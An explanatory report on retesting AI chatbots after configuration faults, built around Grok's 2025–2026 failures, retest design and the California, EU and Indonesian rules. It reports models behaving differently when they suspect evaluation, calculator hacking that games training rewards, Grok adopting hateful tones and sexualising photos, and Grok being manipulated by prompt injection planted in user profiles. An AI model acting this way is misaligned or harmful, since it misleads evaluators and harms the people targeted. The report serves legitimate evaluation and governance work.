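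OpenAI also writes that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that the kind of test a model thinks it is taking matters. A model that suspects a capabilities test may respond differently from one that suspects a safety test, so the overall rate of suspicion can fall while the rate of suspecting a safety test stays the same.

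Models are less likely to suspect a test when the retest uses real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the opening part of real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Models suspected a test about as often with these inputs as with live traffic, and much less often than with traditional evaluations. Real conversations from a famous incident may be an exception, because a later model could have learned about them in training.

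### Designing the retest

A retest needs several kinds of input because a repair can fail in several ways. The table uses Grok's July 2025 failure as an example.

| Inputs | What they could reveal |
|---|---|
| The incident threads, with all the text that reached the model | The original fault |
| Reworded versions of those threads | A repair that works only for the original wording |
| Hostile posts about other religions and ethnic groups | A repair that covers only antisemitism |
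| Long threads in which users build on each reply | Escalation over several turns |
| The same inputs on X, in the private app and through the API | A fault that remains on one surface |
| Harmless questions about Hitler, Judaism or the Holocaust | Refusals that the repair has introduced |
| A random sample of recent requests | New faults, and how often users would meet them |
| The incident threads under other plausible system prompts | A fault that the next edit could bring back |

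Before testing the repair, the developer should run the faulty configuration on the incident inputs. If that configuration passes, as Claude Code's length limits did in Anthropic's first evaluations, the test can't detect the fault, and a pass by the repaired product isn't evidence that the repair worked. This check also helps when the inputs are worded like a test, because if the fault appears under the faulty configuration, the model clearly doesn't suppress it when tested.

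The developer should retest with the live product's sampling settings. Setting the temperature to zero makes results easier to repeat, but Miller shows that it can change the average score and sometimes increase the variance. Running each prompt several times is a better way to deal with randomness. When Moshood and colleagues reran the prompts that their judges had flagged, only about 80% of the new replies again counted as compliance, so a single run would sometimes have missed the behaviour.

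The repaired product should then answer the same inputs as the configuration that ran before the incident. Comparing the answers in pairs can reveal a difference that the totals hide. Suppose that testers send 1,000 harmless requests to both versions:

| | New version answers | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version answers** | 910 | 25 |
| **Old version refuses** | 5 | 60 |

The old version refused 65 harmless requests, and the new one refused 85 of the same set. The versions disagreed on only 30 requests, and the new one was stricter in 25 of them. If neither version were stricter overall, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 3,000 tests, so the repair has almost certainly made the product refuse more harmless requests. Had the totals come from two unrelated samples, the difference could easily have been chance (p ≈ 0.09). If a retest left out harmless requests,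 a developer could pass it by making the product refuse nearly everything.

For the random sample, the developer can adapt the method of Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. They used it to predict how often new models would misbehave after release, and checked the predictions against live traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

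For GPT-5.4, the method was about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same, because many rates hardly changed. The largest error was for calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training rewards. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the live product. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

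This matters even more after a configuration fault, because the fault is in the environment around the model, and a retest on an imperfect copy of that environment could leave out the component that failed. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that simulated conversations with customer-service agents caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the software to interpret them. But the test used stand-ins for any tools that could change data, so it didn't check the real tools' side effects or stored data.

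Outsiders can run a weaker version of the replay. OpenAI took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, generated new replies with five of its models, and graded them for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues report that the predictions were less accurate than those from private data but still informative. WildChat users volunteered their chats, some of them years ago, so the collection may under-represent sensitive subjects and newer uses. It also can't reproduce the public threads on X.

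*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes how to organise behavioural tests over time. The regression suite runs after changes to the model, prompts, retrieval ranking or major documents. It includes earlier failures, and successful red-team attacks are added as new cases. The tests look for broken requirements, such as a weakened refusal, and do not require identical text. Zhou applied the framework to an assistant for clinical-research software, but did not measure whether it prevented more failures than other approaches.

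Zhou also recommends *shadow deployment*, in which a product produces outputs for real work but nobody acts on them. This suits a paused chatbot particularly well. While @grok was offline, xAI could have had the repaired version write replies to new posts without publishing them. The model would have received current threads and search results, and staff could have read its replies before any reached the public. A shadow test can't show how users would react to the replies, so a limited release is still needed afterwards.

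The developer needs to write down a stopping rule before the limited release begins. Suppose it would accept one serious failure in 100,000 replies but not one in 10,000. It could release the product to 1% of users, who together receive 10,000 replies a day, and stop if a second failure occurs within the first 30,000 replies, or about three days. A product with the acceptable failure rate would trigger this rule only about 4% of the time, compared with about 80% for one with the unacceptable rate.

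The rule works only if someone finds the failures. Reading all 30,000 replies at 20 seconds each would take about 170 hours, a modest amount of work for a large company. The numbers above no longer hold if several failures come from one thread, so the developer should limit how many replies each thread contributes. Stopping is also much easier if the developer can still restore the last sound configuration.

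## What happened after products were cleared

Neither Google nor xAI published results from a limited release of this kind. Evidence about how their products behaved afterwards comes mostly from users, reporters and outside researchers, and most of it concerns Grok.

Headlines about a repaired product failing again may refer to several different events. If testers rerun the original inputs on the repaired surface before anything else changes, and the fault appears, the repair did not work. If the product passes at first and fails after a later update, the update is the first cause to check. If other inputs produce bad output through a different mechanism, the product has a different fault, even if the output looks the same. The table sorts the later events by how they relate to an earlier fault.

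| Later event | Earlier fault | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude drops probable tokens, August 2025 | The same symptom, December 2024 | Same symptom, back after a new change removed the workaround |
| GPT-5.5 mentions goblins, 2026 | GPT-5.4's goblins | Same habit, which training had put in the weights |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | "White genocide" replies, May 2025 | Different behaviour, but unintended text had again reached the prompt |
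| Grok 4 gives its surname as Hitler, July 2025 | Grok's antisemitic posts | New fault, fed by publicity about the old one |
| Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions, July 2025 | None | Separate fault in a new model |
| Grok 4 adopts a white nationalist tone, July 2025 | Grok's antisemitic posts | Related weakness, at a user's request |
| Grok's chatbot sexualises photos, January 2026 | The same behaviour in public posts on X | Repair that left one surface mostly uncovered |
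| Grok repeats claims from users' profiles, August 2026 | Grok's antisemitic posts | Similar weakness, by a new route |

The clearest recurrences happened at Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies documented them. Anthropic's workaround prevented the symptom for about eight months. A retest during that time would probably have passed, even though the deeper bug was still in the code.

No outsider appears to have rerun the threads of 8 July 2025 on the repaired Grok, so xAI's claim that it fixed that fault remains neither refuted nor independently confirmed.

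### Grok 4 and the "MechaHitler" meme

On 13 July 2025, about a day after @grok returned, the user Riley Goodside posted that Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version of Grok 4, had given its surname as "Hitler" and no other text, as Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) reports.

xAI explained the answer two days later, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Grok 4 has no surname, so when a user asked for one it searched the internet. The search found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and the model took its answer from there.

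The meme existed only because of the incident on 8 July. Before then, a search prompted by the same question would not have found it. Afterwards, many posts and articles online connected Grok's name with Hitler's. The search could now retrieve these, so the model's answer could change without any edit to its weights, prompt or search code.

A retest that depends on the old environment can miss this kind of fault. Developers often save search results and reuse them so that tests are comparable. Results saved on 6 July would not have contained the meme, so Grok could have passed every time. Live search would have exposed the fault only if a tester had asked Grok its surname. xAI said that it had simulated the posts and threads behind the original incident, but these may not have included that question.

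A retest after a public failure should include questions about the product and the incident, with live search on. The developer needs to repeat those questions for some time after the product returns, because coverage of the incident keeps growing.

The second fault described in xAI's statement had little to do with the incident. The Decoder reports that when a user asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, the model searched X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance in its written reasoning. Users saw similar searches on abortion and immigration, but a question about the best type of mango did not trigger one.

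Grok 4's system prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, but none to consult Musk. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok 4 by xAI, and so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. Asking "Who should one" support produced a longer answer that compared several positions, while asking "Who do you" support could lead the model to look up Musk's posts. Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody at xAI had intended the model to consult Musk's views.

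xAI responded to both faults by editing prompts. One new line told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to the second instruction, which suggests that users could still get Grok to search by telling it to.

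These edits treat the symptoms, as xAI partly acknowledged. By 13 July it had written in a comment in Grok 4's prompt that relying on its developers' public statements was not the desired policy, and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". xAI was thus at least partly blaming the model for this fault. A day or so earlier, it had blamed a prompt for a different fault, the antisemitic posts, and called the cause independent of the underlying model. xAI's statement of 15 July described only changes to prompts.

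xAI also seems to have made other edits at about the same time. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that the company appeared to have removed lines that let Grok 4 be politically incorrect and gave it a "fantastic" dry sense of humour, so outsiders can't tell which edit produced any later improvement.

### CNN's test of Grok 4

In CNN's test during the same period, Grok agreed to discuss Jews in "an edgy, white nationalist tone," while Gemini and ChatGPT refused. The correspondent, Hadas Gold, had paid for the upgraded version of each product.

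Grok's reply called Jews "the ultimate string-pullers" and claimed they controlled banks and television. Gold noticed that Grok had flagged the subject as sensitive but answered anyway. Mediaite reports that CNN repeated the experiment several times over several days, so the reply was not a one-off. By the Sunday before the broadcast, Grok 4 no longer responded the same way.

CNN's test resembles the July fault because the model again followed a hateful tone, although this time a user had asked for it. CNN also used the paid Grok 4 chatbot, not the @grok account that xAI had paused and repaired. Passing a retest on the original threads would not have predicted this result.

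The test suggests that Grok would still adopt such a tone after the three operative lines were deleted, although Grok 4 may not have been the model that wrote the July posts.

It is unclear why the behaviour stopped. xAI was editing Grok 4's prompt at about that time, but it could also have changed a filter or blocked this particular request. xAI did not answer CNN's request for comment. A tester would have to try other tones, other target groups and instructions that don't mention white nationalism to find out whether the fix worked beyond this request.

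### The ADL's comparison of six chatbots

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran a much larger comparison between August and October 2025, after xAI had restored Grok. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (ADL, 2026) reports that the tests covered 37 topics and used survey questions, open-ended requests, multi-step conversations, document summaries and images. The prompts imitated ordinary users rather than people trying to break the product.

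Tom's Guide reports that Grok scored 21 out of 100, compared with 80 for Claude. The other systems scored around 50 or below, according to Jewish Journal's *The Algorithm Knows* (2026).

The testers wanted a model to rebut false claims and direct users to trusted sources. They did not give full credit for a bare refusal, even though a chatbot that declined every antisemitic request would cause little direct harm. A score of 21 therefore does not mean that Grok produced hateful content in 79% of its replies. The score is evidence that Grok was poor at recognising and countering antisemitism months after xAI restored it. It is weaker evidence about whether Grok still tended to volunteer antisemitic remarks, the behaviour that caused the July incident.

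The ADL published no score for Grok from before July, so its results can't show whether xAI's repair made the chatbot better or worse. The ADL also noted that its results capture "a moment in time".

The differences between formats are more useful for designing a retest. On average, the six models did best on survey questions and worst when summarising documents, where some models gave arguments for a hateful theory without any counterargument. Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism*, a summary by a news aggregator, says Grok detected bias at high rates in the survey format but scored zero in some other parts. If that is right, a developer that tested Grok only with survey questions would have found few problems with antisemitism.

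Other ADL research found that all of the most widely used chatbots reject antisemitism less effectively in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*. The threads on 8 July that drew attention in the American press were mostly in English, so a retest built from them could miss this weakness.

### Seven months of Grok's public replies

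For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected what Grok had posted on X between March and early October 2025, which covers the period before, during and after the July incident. Their dataset, also called GrokSet, contains 182,707 threads and about 1.1 million posts. The ADL's researchers, by contrast, wrote their own prompts.

The researchers ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for insults, threats, obscenity and other kinds of abuse. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09% of the total. Three people then read the flagged replies to see what had led to them and found two common patterns.

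Some users asked Grok to play a character. One asked it to translate a message of condolence about floods in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words, and it did. Other users wrote in an aggressive or profane style and Grok answered in kind, which the researchers call *tone mirroring*. One user swore at Grok with a slur while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok's reply was full of profanity but correctly explained the role of heat and muscle proteins.

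Migliarini and colleagues conclude that Grok's safety training is "shallow", because users could get around it by setting a tone or a character. The flagged replies only partly support this. Most were crude rather than dangerous, and giving users the curse words they asked for is hardly a failure of a safety system. The annotators also read only the replies that had gone wrong and did not count how often Grok stayed polite with hostile users, so the study can't establish how much a hostile tone raises the risk. Grok did resist in one conversation in the collection, where a user asked how a cartoon princess would deal with "jewish subversion" and Grok objected that the phrase was "conspiracy stuff" that didn't belong in the story.

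xAI blamed tone mirroring for the July incident, but the published results don't show whether mirroring became rarer after the repair, because they combine all seven months and don't separate the 16 hours when the faulty update was live.

The incident would also be a tiny part of the sample. Migliarini and colleagues collected threads in six-hour blocks, normally up to 300 per block but only about 150 in July, while they were adjusting their software. The faulty code ran from 06:00 to 22:13 Universal Time on 8 July. If the blocks started at midnight, that period overlaps three of them, which would hold about 450 threads, or about 0.25% of the collection.

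xAI deleted many posts after the incident, and the researchers warn that moderation may have removed serious failures from those threads before they collected the data. Detoxify recorded no threats and no attacks on people's identity in the seven months, although Grok praised Hitler and advised users on assaulting a named man during that time. Detoxify may also miss antisemitism that contains no abusive words. The 0.09% is therefore a lower bound on Grok's failures and is weak evidence of how Grok behaved on 8 July.

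Every post in the same collection has a timestamp, so other researchers could leave out the incident and compare the rate of flagged replies before 7 July with the rate after 12 July. If the 366 cases split about evenly between two periods with similar numbers of replies, a change of less than about 20% would be hard to distinguish from chance, but a large fall would be visible. The dataset also counts the missing posts in each thread, and a jump in that count on 8 July could give a rough idea of how much xAI removed.

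The comparison would still not isolate the effect of the deleted instructions. One flagged insult dates from March 2025, before the July update, but Grok may already have had similar instructions then, because some of the text that xAI appended in July resembles Grok prompts from that spring. xAI also launched a new model in the same week as the repair.

### Image editing in January 2026

Grok's next large failure came at the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, when users of X asked it to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis, lingerie or provocative poses. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok produced tens of thousands of sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. xAI called this an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing its safeguards, as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes*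 (2026).

The first restriction came on 9 January, when Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate and edit images, though people could still generate images without one in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A critic in Fortune (2026) objected that this put no "meaningful limitations" on the model itself. That seems right, since a paying user could presumably make the same request and get the same image.

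On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X also blocked Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts and promised further limits in places where such content is illegal, but did not name those places. Officials generally welcomed the changes, although the European Commission was more cautious and later opened an investigation.

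Nine reporters, six men and three women based in the US and the UK, then tested the result, as Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes. They gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, with invented stories in which the person had not consented. They did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the counts.

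| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January 2026 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January 2026 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 cases in the first batch, the reporters told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they told it they would use the pictures to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child and definitely did not consent, and Grok still produced two images of him in a bikini. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request.

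The lower rate in the second batch may not reflect any improvement. With samples this small, a difference of 14 percentage points or more would occur by chance about one time in ten. Some requests were follow-ups in the same conversation, which weakens the evidence further. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed anything between the two dates.

Grok produced no sexualised image of the person in 24 of the 98 attempts, but only seven of those attempts returned a message calling the request inappropriate. Others ended with no response, a generic error message or pictures of different people. A tester who counted every missing image as a refusal would have overestimated how often Grok identified requests as inappropriate.

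X's restrictions applied mainly to public posts, whereas the reporters used the chatbot. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing images in the same large numbers. The restrictions therefore seem to have worked to some extent on public posts, but the fault remained in the chatbot. Even this partial success is in some doubt, because *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News, says that the news site MediaNama saw the public account continue to undress women in users' photographs and found that restrictions varied between paid accounts.

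The chatbot was still producing the images in the second batch, two weeks after X's announcement, so a delay in putting the restrictions fully in place is unlikely to explain all the failures. It might explain some in the first batch, which began on the day of the announcement.

xAI did not publish a diagnosis that separated the image model's weights from the filters and instructions around it. The episode is still relevant to configuration repairs because X blocked the output on one surface and left the underlying ability available on another. A developer that repairs a product this way has to add and test a separate block for every surface, including ones it launches later.

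### Claims planted in users' profiles

In August 2026, Grok repeated a false accusation that Elon Musk had committed a serious crime, then called for his assassination. InternetUA (2026), citing Futurism, reports that users had put the provocative claims in their own profiles and manipulated Grok into repeating them. When users asked Grok for an explanation, its replies attributed the posts to what an IBTimes UK headline calls a "prompt-injection glitch" (*Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, 2026). Prompt injection means planting text in material that a model will read, so that the model treats the text as an instruction.

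Grok's own diagnosis is weak evidence, but the reports suggest that text from users' profiles was reaching the model along with their posts. Thirteen months earlier, Grok had also repeated users' words as its own, and xAI had described a similar weakness, saying that the faulty instructions made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts".

The route was different, however, and nobody has shown that the old instructions had returned. A regression suite made from the July 2025 threads might include every post but use invented profiles to protect people's privacy. Grok could pass that suite and still repeat a claim from a real profile. InternetUA mentions another episode between the two, in which Grok praised Musk excessively and ranked him as a greater genius than Isaac Newton. A developer that treated these episodes as the same fault would have trouble choosing a repair.

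### Products that returned without trouble

This list of failures would give a misleading estimate of how often repaired products fail again, because reporters cover recurrences but have little reason to write about a product that works normally after its return.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 products return to service and 20 fail again. The press reports 18 of those failures, but researchers document only 4 of the 80 products that had no further trouble. The public record then contains 22 cases, and 82% of them are failures, about four times the true rate of 20%.

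Incident databases can add to the imbalance because they record failures and have no obvious place for good results. The OECD's AI incident monitor recorded the Reuters retest as a new incident, under the title *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). It also logged the ADL's study, in which Grok did worst, as *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). The ADL's own press release had emphasised the differences between six models and Claude's good performance, and it did not give Grok's score.

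Grok also gets more scrutiny than most products. It answers in public, many users try to provoke it, and its owner is famous. A similar weakness in a company's internal assistant might never become known, so closer scrutiny may explain part of the difference between Grok's record and those of other products.

Fading attention has the opposite effect and hides mild recurrences. After the July 2025 incident, according to an article in The Forward, the company fixed the issue "and everyone moved on". A dramatic failure would draw attention again, but a small one might not. Scarso and colleagues discovered the unannounced change in Grok's web scores that November only because they were already taking repeated measurements.

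There is little evidence on whether the repair to Gemini's images of people lasted, although it is the obvious candidate for a lasting repair. In January 2026 Gemini refused all of the Reuters requests to sexualise photographs without consent. That is a good result, but it concerns a different fault and doesn't show whether Gemini still produces implausible images of Vikings or refuses harmless subjects.

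Outsiders could easily test whether Gemini still has the fault. They could request the historical subjects that failed in February 2024, perhaps 100 times each, and repeat ordinary requests that the old feature wrongly refused. The results would show how well Gemini handles those requests now, but not how much it has improved, because Google never published a failure rate from before the pause. Until someone runs such a test, a lack of complaints could mean that the fault is gone, that it is too rare to attract attention, or that users have stopped looking for it.

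The evidence that Anthropic's repairs of September 2025 held is somewhat better. When users complained about Claude Code the following spring, Anthropic investigated and traced the complaints to three new faults in the product around the model. It also said that its inference layer, where two of the 2025 faults had been, was unaffected. Anthropic had good reason to look for the old faults, so its finding different ones is more convincing than a lack of further reports would be, although the evidence comes from the developer itself.

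Developers could make quiet returns visible by committing in advance to later tests. When a company restores a product, it could publish the dates on which it will rerun the inputs from the incident, such as 30, 90 and 365 days later, and then release the results, good or bad. On that schedule, Google would have published three sets of results for Gemini's images of people by the end of August 2025.

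## What regulators ask for before or after a return to service

A company could voluntarily publish later test results of this kind, but the laws closest to the subject do not clearly require it. California regulates the release of powerful models and the European Union regulates risky new functions on large platforms, but neither specifically addresses a chatbot's return after a configuration fault. In early 2026 a few governments blocked Grok outright, which allowed them to set conditions for its return.

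### California's trigger is a new or modified model

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

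The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Nobody has to approve the report, so a developer can publish it and release the model on the same day.

Whether a new system prompt "substantially modifies" a model is open to argument. The Act defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This resembles common definitions of a whole AI system, which arguably includes a chatbot's prompt and filters.

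Most of the other wording suggests a narrower reading. The computing threshold includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but a prompt edit uses no training computation. The Act also refers to a model's "combination with other software", which implies that the surrounding software is separate from the model. A prompt edit alone therefore probably doesn't require a new report.

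Under the Act, each large developer decides when a model has been modified enough to need a report, and must explain how it decides in a published safety framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A developer could choose a definition that covers prompts and filters. xAI's framework of December 2025 does not appear to include a definition (xAI, 2025), and neither does the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

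The June version lists events after which xAI "may" run a smaller evaluation, including a serious incident and a change in the model's use or integration that materially increases risk. Either could cover a fault like the one in July 2025, whichever layer it came from, but the word "may" lets xAI decide whether to run the evaluation.

The Act could still apply indirectly to some prompt edits. xAI lists system prompts among its safeguards, alongside filters and safety training, and uses the prompts to enforce its basic refusal policy. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so removing those instructions from a live prompt might breach the Act even if the model's weights had not changed. But the framework mainly concerns weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so an instruction to match the tone of a post would be hard to fit into it. xAI also reserves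 the right to change its approach.

An earlier California law has a broader trigger. According to the digest at the start of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, it applies to any substantial modification of a generative AI "system or service", which could conceivably include a rewritten prompt. But it only requires developers to document their training data, which a prompt edit doesn't change. xAI's disclosure under that law gives the month each Grok model began training, but not which model was answering on X at any given time, which is what outsiders needed to know in July 2025.

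### Most faults are too small to report

SB 53 separately requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
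- A catastrophic risk materialises. The Act reserves this term for certain kinds of event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

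A configuration fault could cause some of these, and the developer would then have to report it. The well-known cases are much less severe. The table applies both of the Act's duties to four of them, assuming that the Act was in force each time and that the language models were large enough to be covered.

| Event | Transparency report? | Incident report? |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions reach Grok's prompt, July 2025 | Probably not | No |
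| Anthropic adds length limits to Claude Code's prompt, April 2026 | Probably not | No |
| OpenAI releases the flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, if the retraining was a substantial modification | No |
| Gemini draws people again, using Imagen 3, August 2024 | Only if Imagen 3 was a frontier model | No |

Even if an incident had to be reported, the public would learn little about the repair. The reporting form must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it need not include the cause, the fix or any test results. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027.

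The Act gives the location of the fault some legal weight in one place, its definition of catastrophic risk. That definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". A developer that called a system prompt or configuration fault "independent of the underlying language model", as xAI did in July 2025, would in effect be claiming this exclusion.

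Ablating the prompt would not be enough to support the claim, because it can't rule out that the model's weights made the harm possible. The developer would need to show that other models failed in much the same way, or that the harm came from software that would have caused it whatever the model wrote.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could break the law if it knowingly named the wrong layer as the cause of a catastrophic incident. A similar false statement about offensive posts would generally not be covered.

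### What developers' own frameworks promise

Companies that write frameworks to comply with SB 53 often use them in Europe too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also its public summary for the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which is separate from the EU's rules for platforms. The code addresses models that pose "systemic" risks, such as helping people make biological weapons. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has a template for such frameworks that includes a section on updating a model's report. xAI's list of events that may prompt an evaluation is partly meant to show when its own report needs an update.

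OpenAI commits to determining the root cause, scope and impact of safety incidents and to addressing root causes over the longer term. It will hold a retrospective "if needed" and report incidents to authorities if the law requires it. xAI may shut a system down completely until it has a more targeted response, and may hold a post-mortem afterwards. Neither company specifies what result a paused system must achieve before it can return to service.

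xAI's earlier framework did set two numerical conditions for deploying a system. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and its dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK had to be below one in two. A model that was dishonest in 49% of the cases would have met the second condition. The June 2026 version does not repeat either figure. Neither condition would have detected antisemitic replies, but they show that a developer can commit to a threshold in public.

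OpenAI's framework has a more useful idea for configuration changes. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. A developer could include "someone removes the output filter" or "the system prompt no longer contains these instructions" among these conditions. Such a change would then automatically reopen the decision, even if the model's weights were the same.

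### Europe's platform rules look at the function

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires X, as a very large online platform, to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including the spread of illegal content. X must also send the European Commission a special risk assessment before it deploys functions with a critical impact on those risks. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had met these obligations for Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*). SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* lists possible breaches of Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the DSA.

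This trigger depends on what a function does on the platform, so X could not avoid the duty just by showing that Grok's weights were unchanged. There is a good case that a new instruction letting Grok undress people in photographs would count as a risky new function. It is less clear that an instruction to be more engaging would count, even though xAI blamed such an instruction for much of the July incident.

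It is also unclear whether restoring a paused function counts as deploying it. An exact rollback would restore a version the platform had already run, so a new assessment might add little. When xAI restored @grok, it had reorganised the surrounding code and may have changed the model, so there is a stronger case for treating that return as a new deployment. The Commission's eventual decision could clarify this, but it may focus on the original launch of Grok's functions.

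The DSA's rule also relies on the platform to recognise which of its functions are risky. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that none of the three annual risk reports X has published mentions Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" because X judged its controls adequate. Vergnolle cites an estimate that Grok users later produced at least 23,000 such images. She argues for tougher enforcement, but her example shows how a duty based on effects can fail when the company judges the effects itself.

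The Commission sent a request for information about the July posts in September 2025, about two months after Grok returned to X, according to Sigmalive's Greek-language news report *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. The formal investigation began only after the image-editing scandal. Vergnolle still treated it as unresolved on 3 December 2026, nearly 17 months after xAI put @grok back into service.

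The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* reports that, while an investigation is open, the Commission can impose interim measures if X fails to make meaningful changes, and can accept commitments from the company. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had already rejected one of X's repairs, for a reason that did not depend on which layer was at fault. He said that restricting some of Grok's functions to paying subscribers changed nothing, because abuse material is not a "premium" privilege, Sigmalive reports.

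The EU's new ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in early December 2026, also covers what a product can do. This gives developers another reason to fix a fault everywhere the product is available. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban more than it needed to enforce its existing rules.

### Indonesia restored Grok on a written commitment

In January 2026 Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. The Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs had found that the chatbot lacked "explicit and adequate arrangements" against making pornographic content from people's photographs, according to VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*. Because this finding was about the product's safeguards, the ministry did not need to decide whether the weights, the prompt or a missing filter had caused the problem.

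About three weeks later, the ministry began to restore access after X submitted "a written commitment containing concrete steps" to improve the service and prevent abuse (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026). In its letter to the minister, X said it had already put several layers of measures in place (VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*).

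Indonesian officials called Grok's return conditional and said they could review it at any time. They also planned to keep verifying the safeguards, according to *Indonesia Restores Access to Grok on Conditional Basis After X Pledges Safeguards*, a news aggregator's summary on Particle.news. The quoted statements include commitments and design changes, but no failure rate, set of test inputs or threshold that Grok had to meet before returning.

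A test at that point might have shown that Grok still produced such images. Indonesia announced the restoration on 1 February, four days after Reuters reporters finished their second batch of requests, most of which the Grok chatbot still fulfilled. Grok may have been stricter in Indonesia, since X had promised further limits in places where such images are illegal. The ministry could have checked this with little effort before lifting the block by having staff make a few dozen requests from Indonesian accounts through each of Grok's interfaces.

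Verification after the return lets a regulator test the product people are actually using and block it again if it fails, but users bear the risk in the meantime. A ministry that does this should at least say how often it will test and what result would lead it to restore the block. Particle.news reports that Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their bans before Indonesia did, but it doesn't give the conditions.

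### Which changes should trigger a review?

A rule could cover any change that significantly affects safety, whether to the weights, the prompt, a filter or the serving code. The DSA comes closer to this than SB 53 does. The argument for such a rule is that knowing which part of the system changed is a poor guide to the harm. By xAI's account, eleven lines of old text made Grok praise Hitler. Retraining a model, by contrast, can have hardly any effect on what most users see. A rule limited to modified models would cover the retraining but not the change to Grok.

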